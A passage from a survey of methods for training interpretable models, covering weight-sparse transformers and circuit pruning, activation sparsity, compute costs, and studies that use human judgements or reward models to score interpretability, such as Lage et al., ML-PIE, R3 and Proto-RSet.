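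They also tried penalizing a smooth estimate of the number of nonzero weights. On a toy language task, the penalty gave slightly higher prediction losses than the budget at every level of sparsity. Strong penalties often switched off all the weights, and the model could no longer learn. The researchers had to limit how much sparsity the penalty rewarded.

### Isolating the part that does a task

To test whether sparse models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, small parts of a network that are enough to do a particular task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well, a process called pruning.

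Pruning gives every node a switch s, which is either 1 (keep) or 0 (delete). A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer takes a number from the residual stream or adds one to it. Deleting a node freezes its activation x at its average over the training data, x̄, so that it no longer carries information about the current input. The software then looks for the switches that minimise

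$$L_{\text{task}}(s) + c\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{where node } i \text{ outputs } s_i x_i + (1 - s_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

The constant c sets the penalty for keeping each node. The objective resembles one with an interpretability penalty, but minimizing it changes only the switches, not the model's weights. The researchers usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. They then counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes and used the geometric mean of this count over the 20 tasks as their measure of interpretability.

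Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers deleted only the circuit from the full model, its performance on the task collapsed. With the total number of weights fixed, making a model sparser shrank its circuits but made its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, since there were more places to put those weights. Longer training improved predictions but generally made circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a continuing challenge.

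### Two circuits that people could read

A small circuit isn't necessarily understandable, so the researchers also studied some by hand. They chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model predicts. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses 9.

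In the second task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers could predict from this that the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a flat list with one has 0.05. In a nested list of 200 tokens, the average falls to 0.01, which is lower than the short flat list's. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than circuit size, because the researchers used the circuit to predict errors that nobody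 had looked for, and found them in the full model, with nothing deleted.

The bracket circuit was harder to isolate, though. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

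### Whether pruning finds the model's own method

Pruning searches through so many combinations of nodes that it might find one that gives the right answers on its own but does not reflect how the full model does the task. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, tested this with sparse models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly replicated. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ended in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

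Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95 per cent of the time. The corresponding real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes also had different functions before and after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

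The clearest failure came from a task with two names, where the right pronoun depended on the gender of the first. Drori pruned the model using only sentences that paired a man's name with a woman's. A circuit can succeed on these by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced circuits that met the target on the mixed pairs. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the 77 circuits gave it a probability close to zero, so they had captured the wrong rule.

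In most of these tests, Drori deleted nodes by setting them to zero rather than to their average, because this produced smaller circuits. He later thought that averages might have been more faithful to the full model, but with averages, even choosing a pronoun took about 100 nodes. He concluded that the pruning algorithm was at fault and that his results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The results do make the sixteenfold reduction harder to interpret, because it is a reduction in the size of the circuits that pruning finds.

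In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined one weight at a time, without pruning. They deleted a weight, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it in those places leaves the loss only 0.0002 above normal, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the weight's effect. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 per cent of the effect, restoring the weight only in the other places recovered no more than 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half the text.

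About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled in one of OpenAI's sparse models had a rule that passed reliably on new text. The figure was 9.6 per cent for Drori's sparse model, 1.5 per cent for a dense model with the same architecture, and 0.4 per cent for Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on general text. This supports the claim that sparse training changes the model itself. But most of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it does. The rules also covered only a few neighbouring tokens, so the test would miss a weight that responds to the meaning of a sentence.

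### Making activations sparse instead

Zeroing weights limits the connections between a model's parts, while other methods limit how many parts are active at once. Many of these methods build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features. For any input, almost all the features are zero, and a second step reconstructs the original activations from the few that are not. Researchers usually train autoencoders on a finished model, hoping that each feature will match a concept.

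One small experiment trained the autoencoders and the language model together, so that the model would develop activations that were easy to re-express. With an autoencoder at each of n places in the model, the training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\lambda_i\,\frac{E_i}{\lVert X_i\rVert} + S_i\right)$$

Here E_i is the error in reconstructing the activations X_i, λ_i is the weight on that error, and S_i is a penalty for using many features, with its own weight already included. Dividing by ‖X_i‖, the size of the activations, prevents the model from reducing the error by shrinking all its activations, which would not make the autoencoder any better at reconstructing them.

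The model had four layers and learned to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. After training, the researchers discarded the autoencoders and trained new ones on the finished model. They then replaced the model's activations with the new autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how much worse its predictions became. With about 50 active features, predictions worsened less in models trained with the extra terms than in ordinary models, though the gain was unreliable in one layer. Using new autoencoders showed that the model had changed, not just that the old autoencoders had adapted to it.

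Overall performance did not suffer at the settings the researchers chose, and prediction loss was slightly lower, perhaps because the terms reduced overfitting to a very small dataset. When the penalty weights were too large, however, predictions got worse. The researchers assumed that better reconstruction from few features meant a more interpretable model. They acknowledged that a model could also improve its score by merging several concepts into one feature, but they saw no sign of this in the features they looked at.

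It is also possible to build the limit into the model. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP be active at a time. To rate 100 of the neurons, they asked another language model to describe what each responded to, and then to use the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. These predictions were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for a dense model with the same loss, where guessing would give 50 per cent. (Whether such automated scores measure human understanding is a separate question.)

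Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and numbers of active neurons, and fitted a formula to the losses:

$$L(M, K) = 1.696\; M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}$$

M is the width of the MLPs relative to the residual stream, and K is the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03, and making the MLPs about 2.3 times wider cancels this increase. They took this as a sign that highly sparse models may not have to sacrifice performance. But the factor of 2.3 compares two sparse models. Their main sparse model had eight times as many neurons in each MLP as the dense model that matched its loss.

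### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Much of this is because graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on these circuits, compared with about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. Nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form solid blocks, so the software normally multiplies all the zeros as well.

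When only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, skipping the zeros should in principle save time even on the slower circuits. Gao and colleagues found that it saved time once fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were nonzero. Training is harder to speed up because the algorithm must also calculate updates for the zeroed weights to decide which should become nonzero again.

In a forum discussion, a commenter cited the figure of 100 to 1,000 times as evidence that useful amounts of sparsity cripple a model. One of the paper's authors replied that the figure was quite pessimistic, because the team had concentrated on making the method work at all and had put little effort into efficiency. He thought the gap could shrink a lot, but the method would probably never match the training methods of the most advanced models. The paper likewise argues that even custom hardware could not make scattered weights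 as efficient as dense ones. Drori's version of the training code ran about three times as fast as OpenAI's in his tests, so some savings were easy to find, but a threefold saving would still leave a gap of about 30 to 300 times.

Sparse activations appear to need less extra compute. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) put a bottleneck before every MLP that lets through only a few features from a very long list. They saved memory by calculating each feature's pattern of activations from a formula instead of storing it. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the loss that a dense model reached with 3 billion, and each token took about 1.2 times as long. Together, these mean it needed about eight times as much compute. They put the general range at 8 to 14 times.

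The MLPs receive only these features, so the features must be part of the model's computation, whereas those of an autoencoder trained afterwards may not be. On all three tasks that Mack and colleagues tried, changing a model's answer took fewer edits to these features than to an autoencoder's. However, their features scored lower on automated descriptions, at 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of autoencoder on a dense model. The attention layers had no bottleneck because adding one there made the features less interpretable.

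A developer might accept an inefficient model if it helped to explain an efficient one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translated between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single mark instead of a double one. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. In the forum discussion, the author who defended the method argued that even a model 100 times behind the leading ones, which he equated to one GPT generation, would be very valuable for developing a theory of how such systems work.

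### Whether sparsity is the right guess

A more basic objection is that sparsity may be the wrong goal, in which case greater efficiency won't help. One critic of training for interpretability compares it to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city. In this critic's view, the world divides into concepts in a particular way, and networks learn much of that division from training. The critic sees an interpretability penalty as a guess about the division before anyone has discovered it. Decision trees were one such guess, but the random forests of the 2000s, which combined many trees, were about as hard to interpret as today's networks and performed poorly by today's standards.

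The critic grants that there is a lot of sparsity in the world. But a sparsity penalty also has to specify whether to count weights or activations, in which part of the network, and with what formula, and there is little evidence for any of these choices. If a detail is wrong, the trained network will look messy, and the researcher won't know how to correct it. There are so many possible corrections that trial and error will make little progress.

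The researcher who wrote the sparse-transformer paper replied that this argument would be convincing if crude guesses had achieved nothing. Sparse autoencoders assume only that few features are active at once. That isn't enough to determine the right concepts, yet he thought the resulting features were closer to real concepts than individual neurons were. Weight sparsity adds the assumption that few features interact, and circuits that used to require a large, tangled collection of autoencoder features became simple. He thought each constraint had brought researchers a little closer to the right concepts, so it was worth adding more and checking each time whether the model became easier to understand.

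The evidence for the first step is less clear than the reply implies. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models already form as sparse a set of features as autoencoders produce. The bracket circuit and the tests of single weights give the second step better support, though only in small models.

Gao and colleagues found that some concepts in their sparse models were still spread over several nodes, and that too much sparsity in the activations worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size. They also tested how well the circuits worked if each node could take only two values, which would make the nodes easier to describe. Allowing more nonzero weights generally improved performance under this restriction but made the circuits larger. Circuit size and performance with two-valued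 nodes are both reasonable measures of simplicity, and the results do not show which is closer to human understanding.

A biologist in the same discussion described a case that fits the critic's view better. He had trained a model of DNA with sparse activations, hoping to find one neuron for each of two known patterns, both 22 letters long. Instead he found groups of neurons, each active at a single position in a pattern. A chart of the similarities between activations helped him most. It showed structure that he did not think sparsity would have revealed.

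Another commenter suggested using performance to test whether a constraint matches the way the world divides into concepts, since a matching constraint should help a model learn and a wrong one should hinder it. Weight sparsity made predictions worse when the total number of weights stayed the same, but this could happen even if sparsity is the right constraint. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a dense model is a compressed version of a much larger sparse network, so an uncompressed network would need to be larger to perform equally well.

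## Experiments in which people's judgements supply the score

Path length, neighbourhood fidelity and sparsity are all based on guesses about what people find easy to understand. A developer could ask people directly, but this is much slower. Software can calculate a path length thousands of times in a training run, whereas each human judgement takes seconds or minutes, and two people may judge the same model differently. Researchers have therefore either asked people about a few carefully chosen models, or collected a limited number of judgements and fitted a reward model that can predict such judgements as often as training requires.

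### Timing people as they predict a model's answer

Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, measured simulatability with a clock. Participants saw a model and an input, and had to say which answer the model would give. The human-interpretability score of a model M on an input x is

$$\text{HIS}(x, M) = \max\big(0,\; T_{\max} - \bar{T}(x, M)\big)$$

Here T̄(x, M) is the average time people take to answer, and T_max is a cap, set high enough to include every genuine response but low enough to exclude outliers. With a cap of 60 seconds, a model that people can predict in 20 seconds scores 40, and one that takes them 45 seconds scores 15.

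A model's prior probability is proportional to its average score over a sample of inputs. Lage and colleagues kept the Bayesian objective but measured the prior instead of writing a formula for it. Their likelihood treated all models above a chosen accuracy as equally good, so the most probable model was in effect the one in that group that people could predict fastest.

The score in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) ignores people's mistakes. In comments on the paper's NeurIPS page, a reviewer objected that a model people predict quickly but wrongly should count as hard to interpret. The omission probably did little harm in the trials, because participants got more than 85 per cent of the answers right. A search that optimised the score much harder might produce models that people quickly misread.

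For neural networks, the researchers planned to show people a local explanation like LIME's, but with a decision tree instead of a linear formula. They used the simplest tree that reproduced at least 90 per cent of the network's outputs on 10,000 variations of an input. Participants would then predict the tree's output. If the network's output is the same for nearly all the variations, no useful tree can be fitted, and the scoring formula gives the full score, T_max.

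Under this rule, a network can score higher than another even though people find its trees much harder to use. Suppose the cap is 60 seconds, 80 per cent of a network's inputs earn the full score, and people take 30 seconds on the rest. The average is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (60 − 30) = 54. A second network needs a tree for only 5 per cent of inputs, but people take 50 seconds on those. Its average is 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × (60 − 50) = 57.5. More broadly, the reviewers had doubts about the local trees because a network may be easy to explain near each input and still be opaque as a whole.

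### Deciding which models to show people

Lage and colleagues first trained 500 decision trees for each of three datasets and 250 neural networks for a fourth, without using human judgements. They varied the settings to make the models differ. For example, they set the trees' maximum depth to between 1 and 7 questions, and trained the networks in small groups with a term that made their input gradients differ. They rejected any model below an accuracy threshold, which was 95 per cent for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and 80 per cent for predicting from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

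Testing hundreds of models on people would take too long, so a Gaussian process chose which to test. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a quantity for untested cases from the results for similar ones, and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The quantity here was response time, and two models were similar if they relied on the same features to about the same degree. Writing μ for the predicted time and σ for the uncertainty, the next model to test is

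$$M_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{M}\; \big(\mu(M) - \kappa\,\sigma(M)\big)$$

The constant κ sets how much the search favours models with uncertain predictions, and the researchers used 1. If the prediction for model A is 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and for model B 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 8, the formula gives 18 for A and 15 for B. People see model B next, because it might take them much less time. Their times update the Gaussian process, and the cycle repeats.

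The method depends on the measure of similarity, and a reviewer thought this one could mislead. Under this measure, a linear formula with three large coefficients is almost the same as one that also has dozens of tiny coefficients, although people would find the short formula far easier to use.

### Computed proxies that disagree

Before involving people, Lage and colleagues checked whether it matters which proxy is used as the score. They calculated four proxies for every model, using the local trees for networks: the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the total number of nodes in the tree, and the number of features used anywhere in the tree. They then took the best model under each proxy and looked up its rank under the others. Some of these models ranked far down the list under another proxy. A developer who optimises path length when people care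 about the number of features could therefore pass over the best model.

A second simulation compared the error from using too few inputs with the error from using the wrong proxy. The researchers treated one proxy as the truth and calculated it on only a handful of inputs, about as many as a person could manage. They then compared the outcome with that of calculating a different proxy on 1,000 inputs. Using the right proxy on a few inputs could give better results, though networks needed more inputs than trees did. This is the paper's best argument for human testing, but the simulation leaves out the variation between people, because a proxy always gives the same value for the same input.

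### Ten rounds with human judges

The trials with people used only decision trees, on the mushroom and census datasets. The participants were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. Seven people evaluated each census model, and nine evaluated each mushroom model. In each of ten rounds, participants answered eight questions about one tree, and their average response time determined which tree was tested next.

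Response times fell over the ten rounds to about the level of the best trees the proxies had picked. Practice alone might have explained the drop, so the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times. That person got about two seconds faster, a small change compared with the differences between trees. With so few participants, however, the differences between trees were not statistically significant.

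The search on the mushroom data settled on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths, while the search on the census data settled on the tree that used the fewest features. Response times alone guided both searches, since the software had no access to any of the proxies. If the pattern is real, the average path length that Wu and colleagues penalised would have been a suitable proxy for the mushroom task and the second-best one for the census task. Lage and colleagues also cite a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones, which none of the four proxies would predict.

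The human contribution is less certain. A reviewer for NeurIPS noted that none of the trees found with human help beat those found with a proxy, and asked what the human testing had added. The researchers replied that their results supported using these proxies in future. The reviewer accepted this, but thought it would be easier to check proxies by giving people models with different proxy scores and seeing which they understood. The hope had been that human testing would find a model, or a principle, that the proxies would miss.

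The experiment is also quite different from rewarding a model during training. All 500 trees existed before anyone saw them, and people's answers served only to choose one, so the result could be no more understandable than the best of the 500. But with only ten tested models to choose from, there was little opportunity for a model to score well for reasons unrelated to understanding.

### The cost of noisy answers

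Lage and colleagues had hoped to use Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In a pilot, 33 workers answered questions about a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 different workers did the same for a tree with long paths. The mean response time was slightly shorter for the tree with long paths (30.9 seconds, compared with 31.6), but the median was longer (30.3 seconds, compared with 26.9).

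The standard errors, which measure how far an average is likely to be off by chance, were about 3.0 and 2.3 seconds, so the difference between the two averages had a standard error of about 3.8 seconds. Reducing that to 1 second would take roughly 14 times as many workers, or about 800 people for two trees, and would cost about $1,600 at the $2 each worker received. The researchers estimated that a full ten-round run at the pilot's sample sizes would cost about $1,000 and judged that the variation between workers made it not worth the money.

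Using the same few researchers throughout reduced the noise, because a slow reader is slow on every tree, so reading speed doesn't distort the comparison between trees. It also made the result more specific to those readers. Lage and colleagues recommended running such studies with the people who will use the model, who know the task and have more patience.

### Judgements that guide the search while it runs

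In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues built people's judgements into the process that creates the models. Their models were formulas, such as x₁₂ − max(x₁₂, x₅), produced by an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly altered and recombined the best formulas found so far. The algorithm searched for formulas with low error and high interpretability. While it ran, a user saw pairs of formulas and clicked on the more interpretable one. A small neural network learned from the clicks to score new formulas, and the algorithm used these scores as its measure of interpretability.

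To save the user's time, the system collected judgements on the formulas whose scores were least certain. It estimated this uncertainty by scoring each formula ten times, each time with a random quarter of the network's units switched off, and measuring how much the scores varied. A run of 50 generations, with 256 formulas in each, took about ten minutes.

Sixty-one engineering students used the system to predict house prices, credit approval, or both. Virgolin and colleagues compared how different users' networks ranked about 9,000 formulas, using a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the difference expected from random order. Users agreed fairly well, with an average difference of 0.13 between two users' rankings, compared with about 0.25 between a user's ranking and a ranking by formula length. Some pairs of users disagreed much more than the average, so a score fitted to one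 person may work poorly for another.

At the end, the students chose blindly between formulas from their own run and equally accurate ones from runs that had used a fixed measure. That measure was either length or a formula fitted to an earlier survey of 334 people. For the simplest formulas, the students had no real preference. For more complex ones, they favoured their own by roughly 10 to 20 per cent in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth they favoured the formulas chosen for length. The researchers called the advantage marginal. The personalised runs were also slightly less accurate, perhaps because the scores were noisy and kept changing.

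The scoring network's inputs help explain the small gain. The network received six numbers for each formula: its length, and counts of its operations, non-arithmetic operations, nested non-arithmetic operations, constants and variables. These are all computed proxies, so the network could learn from the clicks only how to combine them. The students did not know what x₅ or x₁₂ stood for, so they could judge only a formula's form. A housing expert might have preferred a longer formula whose variables made sense together.

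Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, applied the idea to neural networks by letting a user approve individual neurons. Their method trains an image classifier one layer at a time. After each round of training, the user looks at where each neuron responds on sample images and accepts those that match something meaningful, such as a horizontal line or the colour red. The software freezes the accepted neurons and retrains the others, penalising them for being active and for resembling accepted neurons. This continues until the user has accepted the whole layer or finds no new neurons to accept in a round.

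The networks were tiny, with one or two such layers, and classified handwritten digits. They were as accurate as ordinary networks, at 98.4 per cent on plain digits and 98.6 per cent on coloured ones, and somewhat more robust to adversarial examples. Under a mild attack on the coloured digits, their accuracy fell to 32 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for a network trained only to be sparse and 9 per cent for an ordinary one. But Pan and Zhang did not measure whether people could explain or predict the networks' answers better, and their only evidence of interpretability is pictures of the accepted neurons. The published algorithm has no step for removing neurons that the user never accepts, so a layer could end up with several neurons that look like pen strokes and others that affect the output but were never accepted. Participants in ARC's comment thread had foreseen this weakness.

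### R3, a reward model for explanations

In *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024) used a method much closer to RLHF, which they called R3 after the three steps in the title. They fitted a reward model to human ratings and used it to alter a trained network.

R3 works on a ProtoPNet, an image classifier designed to show the reasons for its classifications. Its first part is an ordinary image network, which turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers. The ProtoPNet compares these lists with its prototypes, which are lists of the same kind, each taken from a patch of a training image. A final layer adds up the similarities to decide the class. The model might classify a bird as a cardinal because one patch resembles a known cardinal's red crest and another resembles its beak. In practice, many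 prototypes match branches or sky, or match the head in one picture and the wing in another.

Li and colleagues looked for the bad prototypes by showing Mechanical Turk workers bird photographs with a coloured overlay marking the area that matched a prototype. Workers rated each overlay from 1 to 5 using a rubric. The starting score depended on how much of the highlighted area covered the bird, and workers could raise or lower it by one point for how characteristic the body part was. Six workers rated each overlay, and the researchers averaged their ratings. They collected 700 rated overlays, used 500 to train the reward model and kept 200 to test it.

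Five hundred ratings make 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers left out pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point and used the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model on about 49,000 comparisons. In 90.09 per cent of 14,000 comparisons from the other 200 overlays, the model picked the one that people had rated higher. That figure describes the easier comparisons, since the close ones were left out. Turning ratings into pairs gives the model more training examples, but they still come from people's ratings of only 500 overlays.

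R3 then changes the prototypes in three ways. Reweighing moves a mediocre prototype towards patches that score well. For prototype p_j, it maximises

$$\sum_{i \in I(p_j)} \frac{r(x_i, p_j)}{\lambda_{\text{dist}}\,\lVert z_i^{*} - p_j \rVert_2^2 + 1}$$

I(p_j) is the set of training images in the prototype's class, z_i* is the patch of image x_i closest to the prototype, and r is the reward for the overlay that the prototype produces on that image. The researchers set λ_dist to 100 to rescale the distances, which are very small. It isn't a penalty weight, since the expression contains no task loss. Each fraction is largest when the prototype coincides with the patch, and this maximum increases with the reward.

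Suppose a class has two images whose nearest patches lie 0.2 apart and have fixed rewards of 0.9 and 0.3. The sum is 0.9/1 + 0.3/(100 × 0.04 + 1) = 0.96 when the prototype is on the higher-reward patch, 0.48 when it is on the other patch, and 0.60 when it is halfway between them. The prototype therefore moves to the higher-reward patch.

Reweighing can't fix a prototype that represents sky, because the closest patches in other images are also sky and all have low rewards. Reselection replaces any prototype whose average reward is below a threshold or that duplicates another prototype of the same class. To find a replacement, R3 draws random patches from images of that class until one has a high enough average reward. In a VGG-19 network with ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, reselection replaced 384 of the 2,000 prototypes and reweighing adjusted 644.

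These changes leave the rest of the network out of step with its prototypes, so the last stage retrains everything with the original ProtoPNet loss. Li and colleagues reported the stages in this order, with reward and precision averaged over six networks:

| Stage | Average reward | Activation precision | Accuracy of VGG-19 with ten prototypes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 0.47 | 73.22 | 77.58 |
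| After reselection | 0.53 | 81.79 | not given |
| After reweighing as well | 0.58 | 86.11 | 50.41 |
| After retraining | 0.60 | 86.83 | 79.60 |

Activation precision measures how much of a prototype's strongest response falls on the bird rather than the background. On the Stanford Cars dataset, the average reward rose from 0.72 to 0.86, and all the networks became slightly more accurate.

### How much R3's figures prove

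The rise in average reward proves little by itself, because R3 chose and moved the prototypes to increase the reward model's output, and the same reward model then scored the result. Any procedure that successfully optimised that output would show an increase, even if it did so by finding patches that the reward model overrates.

Activation precision is a better check because it is calculated from outlines of the birds, independently of the reward model. It rose substantially, so the prototypes did move off the background. But it covers only the part of the rubric that concerns overlap. It doesn't distinguish a prototype that picks out a distinctive wing bar from one that picks out any patch of feathers, and it was unavailable for the cars, which had no outlines. Li and colleagues did not ask human raters to judge the final prototypes, or test whether the changes helped anyone predict the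 classifier's answers.

The rubric also makes it less clear that people supplied the score. Lage and colleagues gave their participants no guidance about what makes a tree understandable, and the results from crowd workers were too noisy to use. Li and colleagues told workers what to look for, found that this made ratings more consistent, and trained a good reward model from 500 of them. But their rubric started from overlap with the bird, so most of what counts as a good explanation was fixed in advance, much as it is with a computed proxy. Where outlines of the bird exist, software could calculate the overlap. The only part of the workers' judgement that an outline could not replace was the one-point adjustment for the body part.

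Li and colleagues concluded that accuracy and interpretability do not conflict in the long run. They argued that background features are shortcuts with limited predictive value, so removing them lowers accuracy only until the network learns to use better ones. Retraining raised accuracy above its starting point in five of the six bird networks and lowered it from 79.75 to 79.48 per cent in the sixth. Their curve illustrating the general relationship is a sketch and was not fitted to data.

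An experiment with fewer ratings suggests that the gain depended on the quality of the rewards and not only on the extra training. Before R3, combining all six networks gave an accuracy of 82.92 per cent. With a reward model trained on only 100 ratings, which ranked 69.5 per cent of test comparisons correctly, R3 reduced this to 77.69 per cent despite the retraining. With 300 ratings the accuracy after R3 was 83.06 per cent, and with 500 it was 84.37 per cent.

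R3 also needed no λ, because it never added the reward to the task loss. It first improved the prototypes without considering accuracy, then restored accuracy by retraining without the reward. Nothing in the retraining loss stops prototypes from drifting back towards the background, but on average they did not. Precision for the VGG-19 network with ten prototypes did fall during retraining, from 82.72 to 81.62.

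Li and colleagues acknowledged three weaknesses. Because people rated one overlay at a time, the reward model cannot detect when a prototype marks the head in one picture and the tail in the next. Some high-scoring prototypes were redundant because they converged on the same part of the image. Raters may also mark down features that help the classifier but look strange to people, such as texture or contrast, in which case the reward makes a model look more sensible by removing features it needs.

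Another limitation is the kind of model used. A ProtoPNet's decision is a sum over its prototypes, so a person who rates a prototype is rating a real part of the computation. Most networks have no parts that people can rate in this way. Even a ProtoPNet uses an ordinary neural network to turn image patches into numbers, so a person may see that the model treats two patches as similar without knowing why.

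### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, returned to choosing among finished models, but with a vastly larger selection. A Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind whose loss is close to the best. Their method, Proto-RSet, takes a trained ProtoPNet, freezes everything except the weights w of the final layer, and describes all the settings of w that keep the loss under a limit θ:

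$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^{*})^{\top} H\,(w - w^{*}) \;\le\; \theta - \ell(w^{*})$$

Here w* is the best setting, ℓ(w*) is its loss, and H describes how steeply the loss rises in each direction away from it. The inequality approximates the loss as a bowl. When a user rejects a prototype, the software looks for settings that satisfy the inequality with that prototype's weight at zero. If the weight is 3 and H is 0.02 in that direction, setting it to zero alone adds ½ × 0.02 × 9 = 0.09 to the loss, which is acceptable if the limit allows an increase of 0.1. Adjusting the other weights can reduce the increase. In one case, when a prototype was removed, the software roughly doubled the weight of another. If no setting works, the software reports that the prototype can't be removed within the limit.

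This method replaces the exchange rate λ with a fixed allowance for lost performance, and it meets the user's requirements exactly. When Donnelly and colleagues instead penalised rejected prototypes and retrained the last layer, those prototypes kept some of their weight.

Thirty-one people recruited online used Proto-RSet to correct a bird classifier trained on doctored photographs, in which each of 100 species had a square of its own colour. Their task was to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. They took 33.6 minutes on average, of which only 2.1 were computing time, and accuracy on validation data fell by half a percentage point. An earlier method that retrains the network after such feedback needed 93.7 minutes of computing. Although the participants all had the same model and the same instruction, the number of prototypes they removed varied widely, averaging 80.8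 with a standard deviation of 44.6. People can differ a lot in their judgements, or in their diligence, even when the question is as concrete as whether a patch shows a coloured square.

A second test bears on the worry that people may reject features a model needs. Donnelly and colleagues examined a classifier of skin lesions with 21 prototypes and picked out ten that either missed the lesion or repeated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. Proto-RSet flagged the tenth as necessary, and accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent when the researchers removed it anyway. That prototype may have captured a real medical feature that looked irrelevant, or it may equally have captured an accident of how doctors took the photographs, which would help on test images from the same collection and fail in another clinic. Accuracy on that collection can't distinguish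 the two, and a reward model trained on human ratings would have penalised the prototype in either case.

For decision trees, the kind of model Lage and colleagues used with people, a developer can now list nearly all the good candidates instead of training 500 models. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that recovers almost the whole Rashomon set of small decision trees, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. Heile and colleagues mention the same motive, that people have preferences which are hard to write into an objective. However, a complete list doesn't reduce the human work, since someone still has to look at the trees.

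*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) also works with prototypes, and addresses the inconsistency that R3's ratings could not detect. Users see several patches that activate the same prototype and decide whether they show the same thing. If not, users sort the patches into two concepts, and the system splits the prototype. The study recruited 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets (birds, cars and pets), and showed them only the ten most suspicious prototypes from each dataset, because people will not review thousands.

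The classifier in *DisParQ* (2026) learns its prototypes without human ratings. After training, 120 participants evaluated it alongside two rival methods. They rated whether the patches for each prototype showed one consistent concept, and DisParQ scored significantly higher than both rivals. They also predicted where in a new image the model would find a given prototype, a question with a right answer. This second task tests whether people understand the model, not just whether they like its explanations. People's answers can serve as independent evidence because the training never optimised for them.

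## Studies of whether interpretability scores measure understanding

People's judgements are slow and noisy, and computed proxies give conflicting results, so a developer who wants to train for interpretability needs a way to tell good scores from bad ones. A score used as a training objective must meet four requirements.

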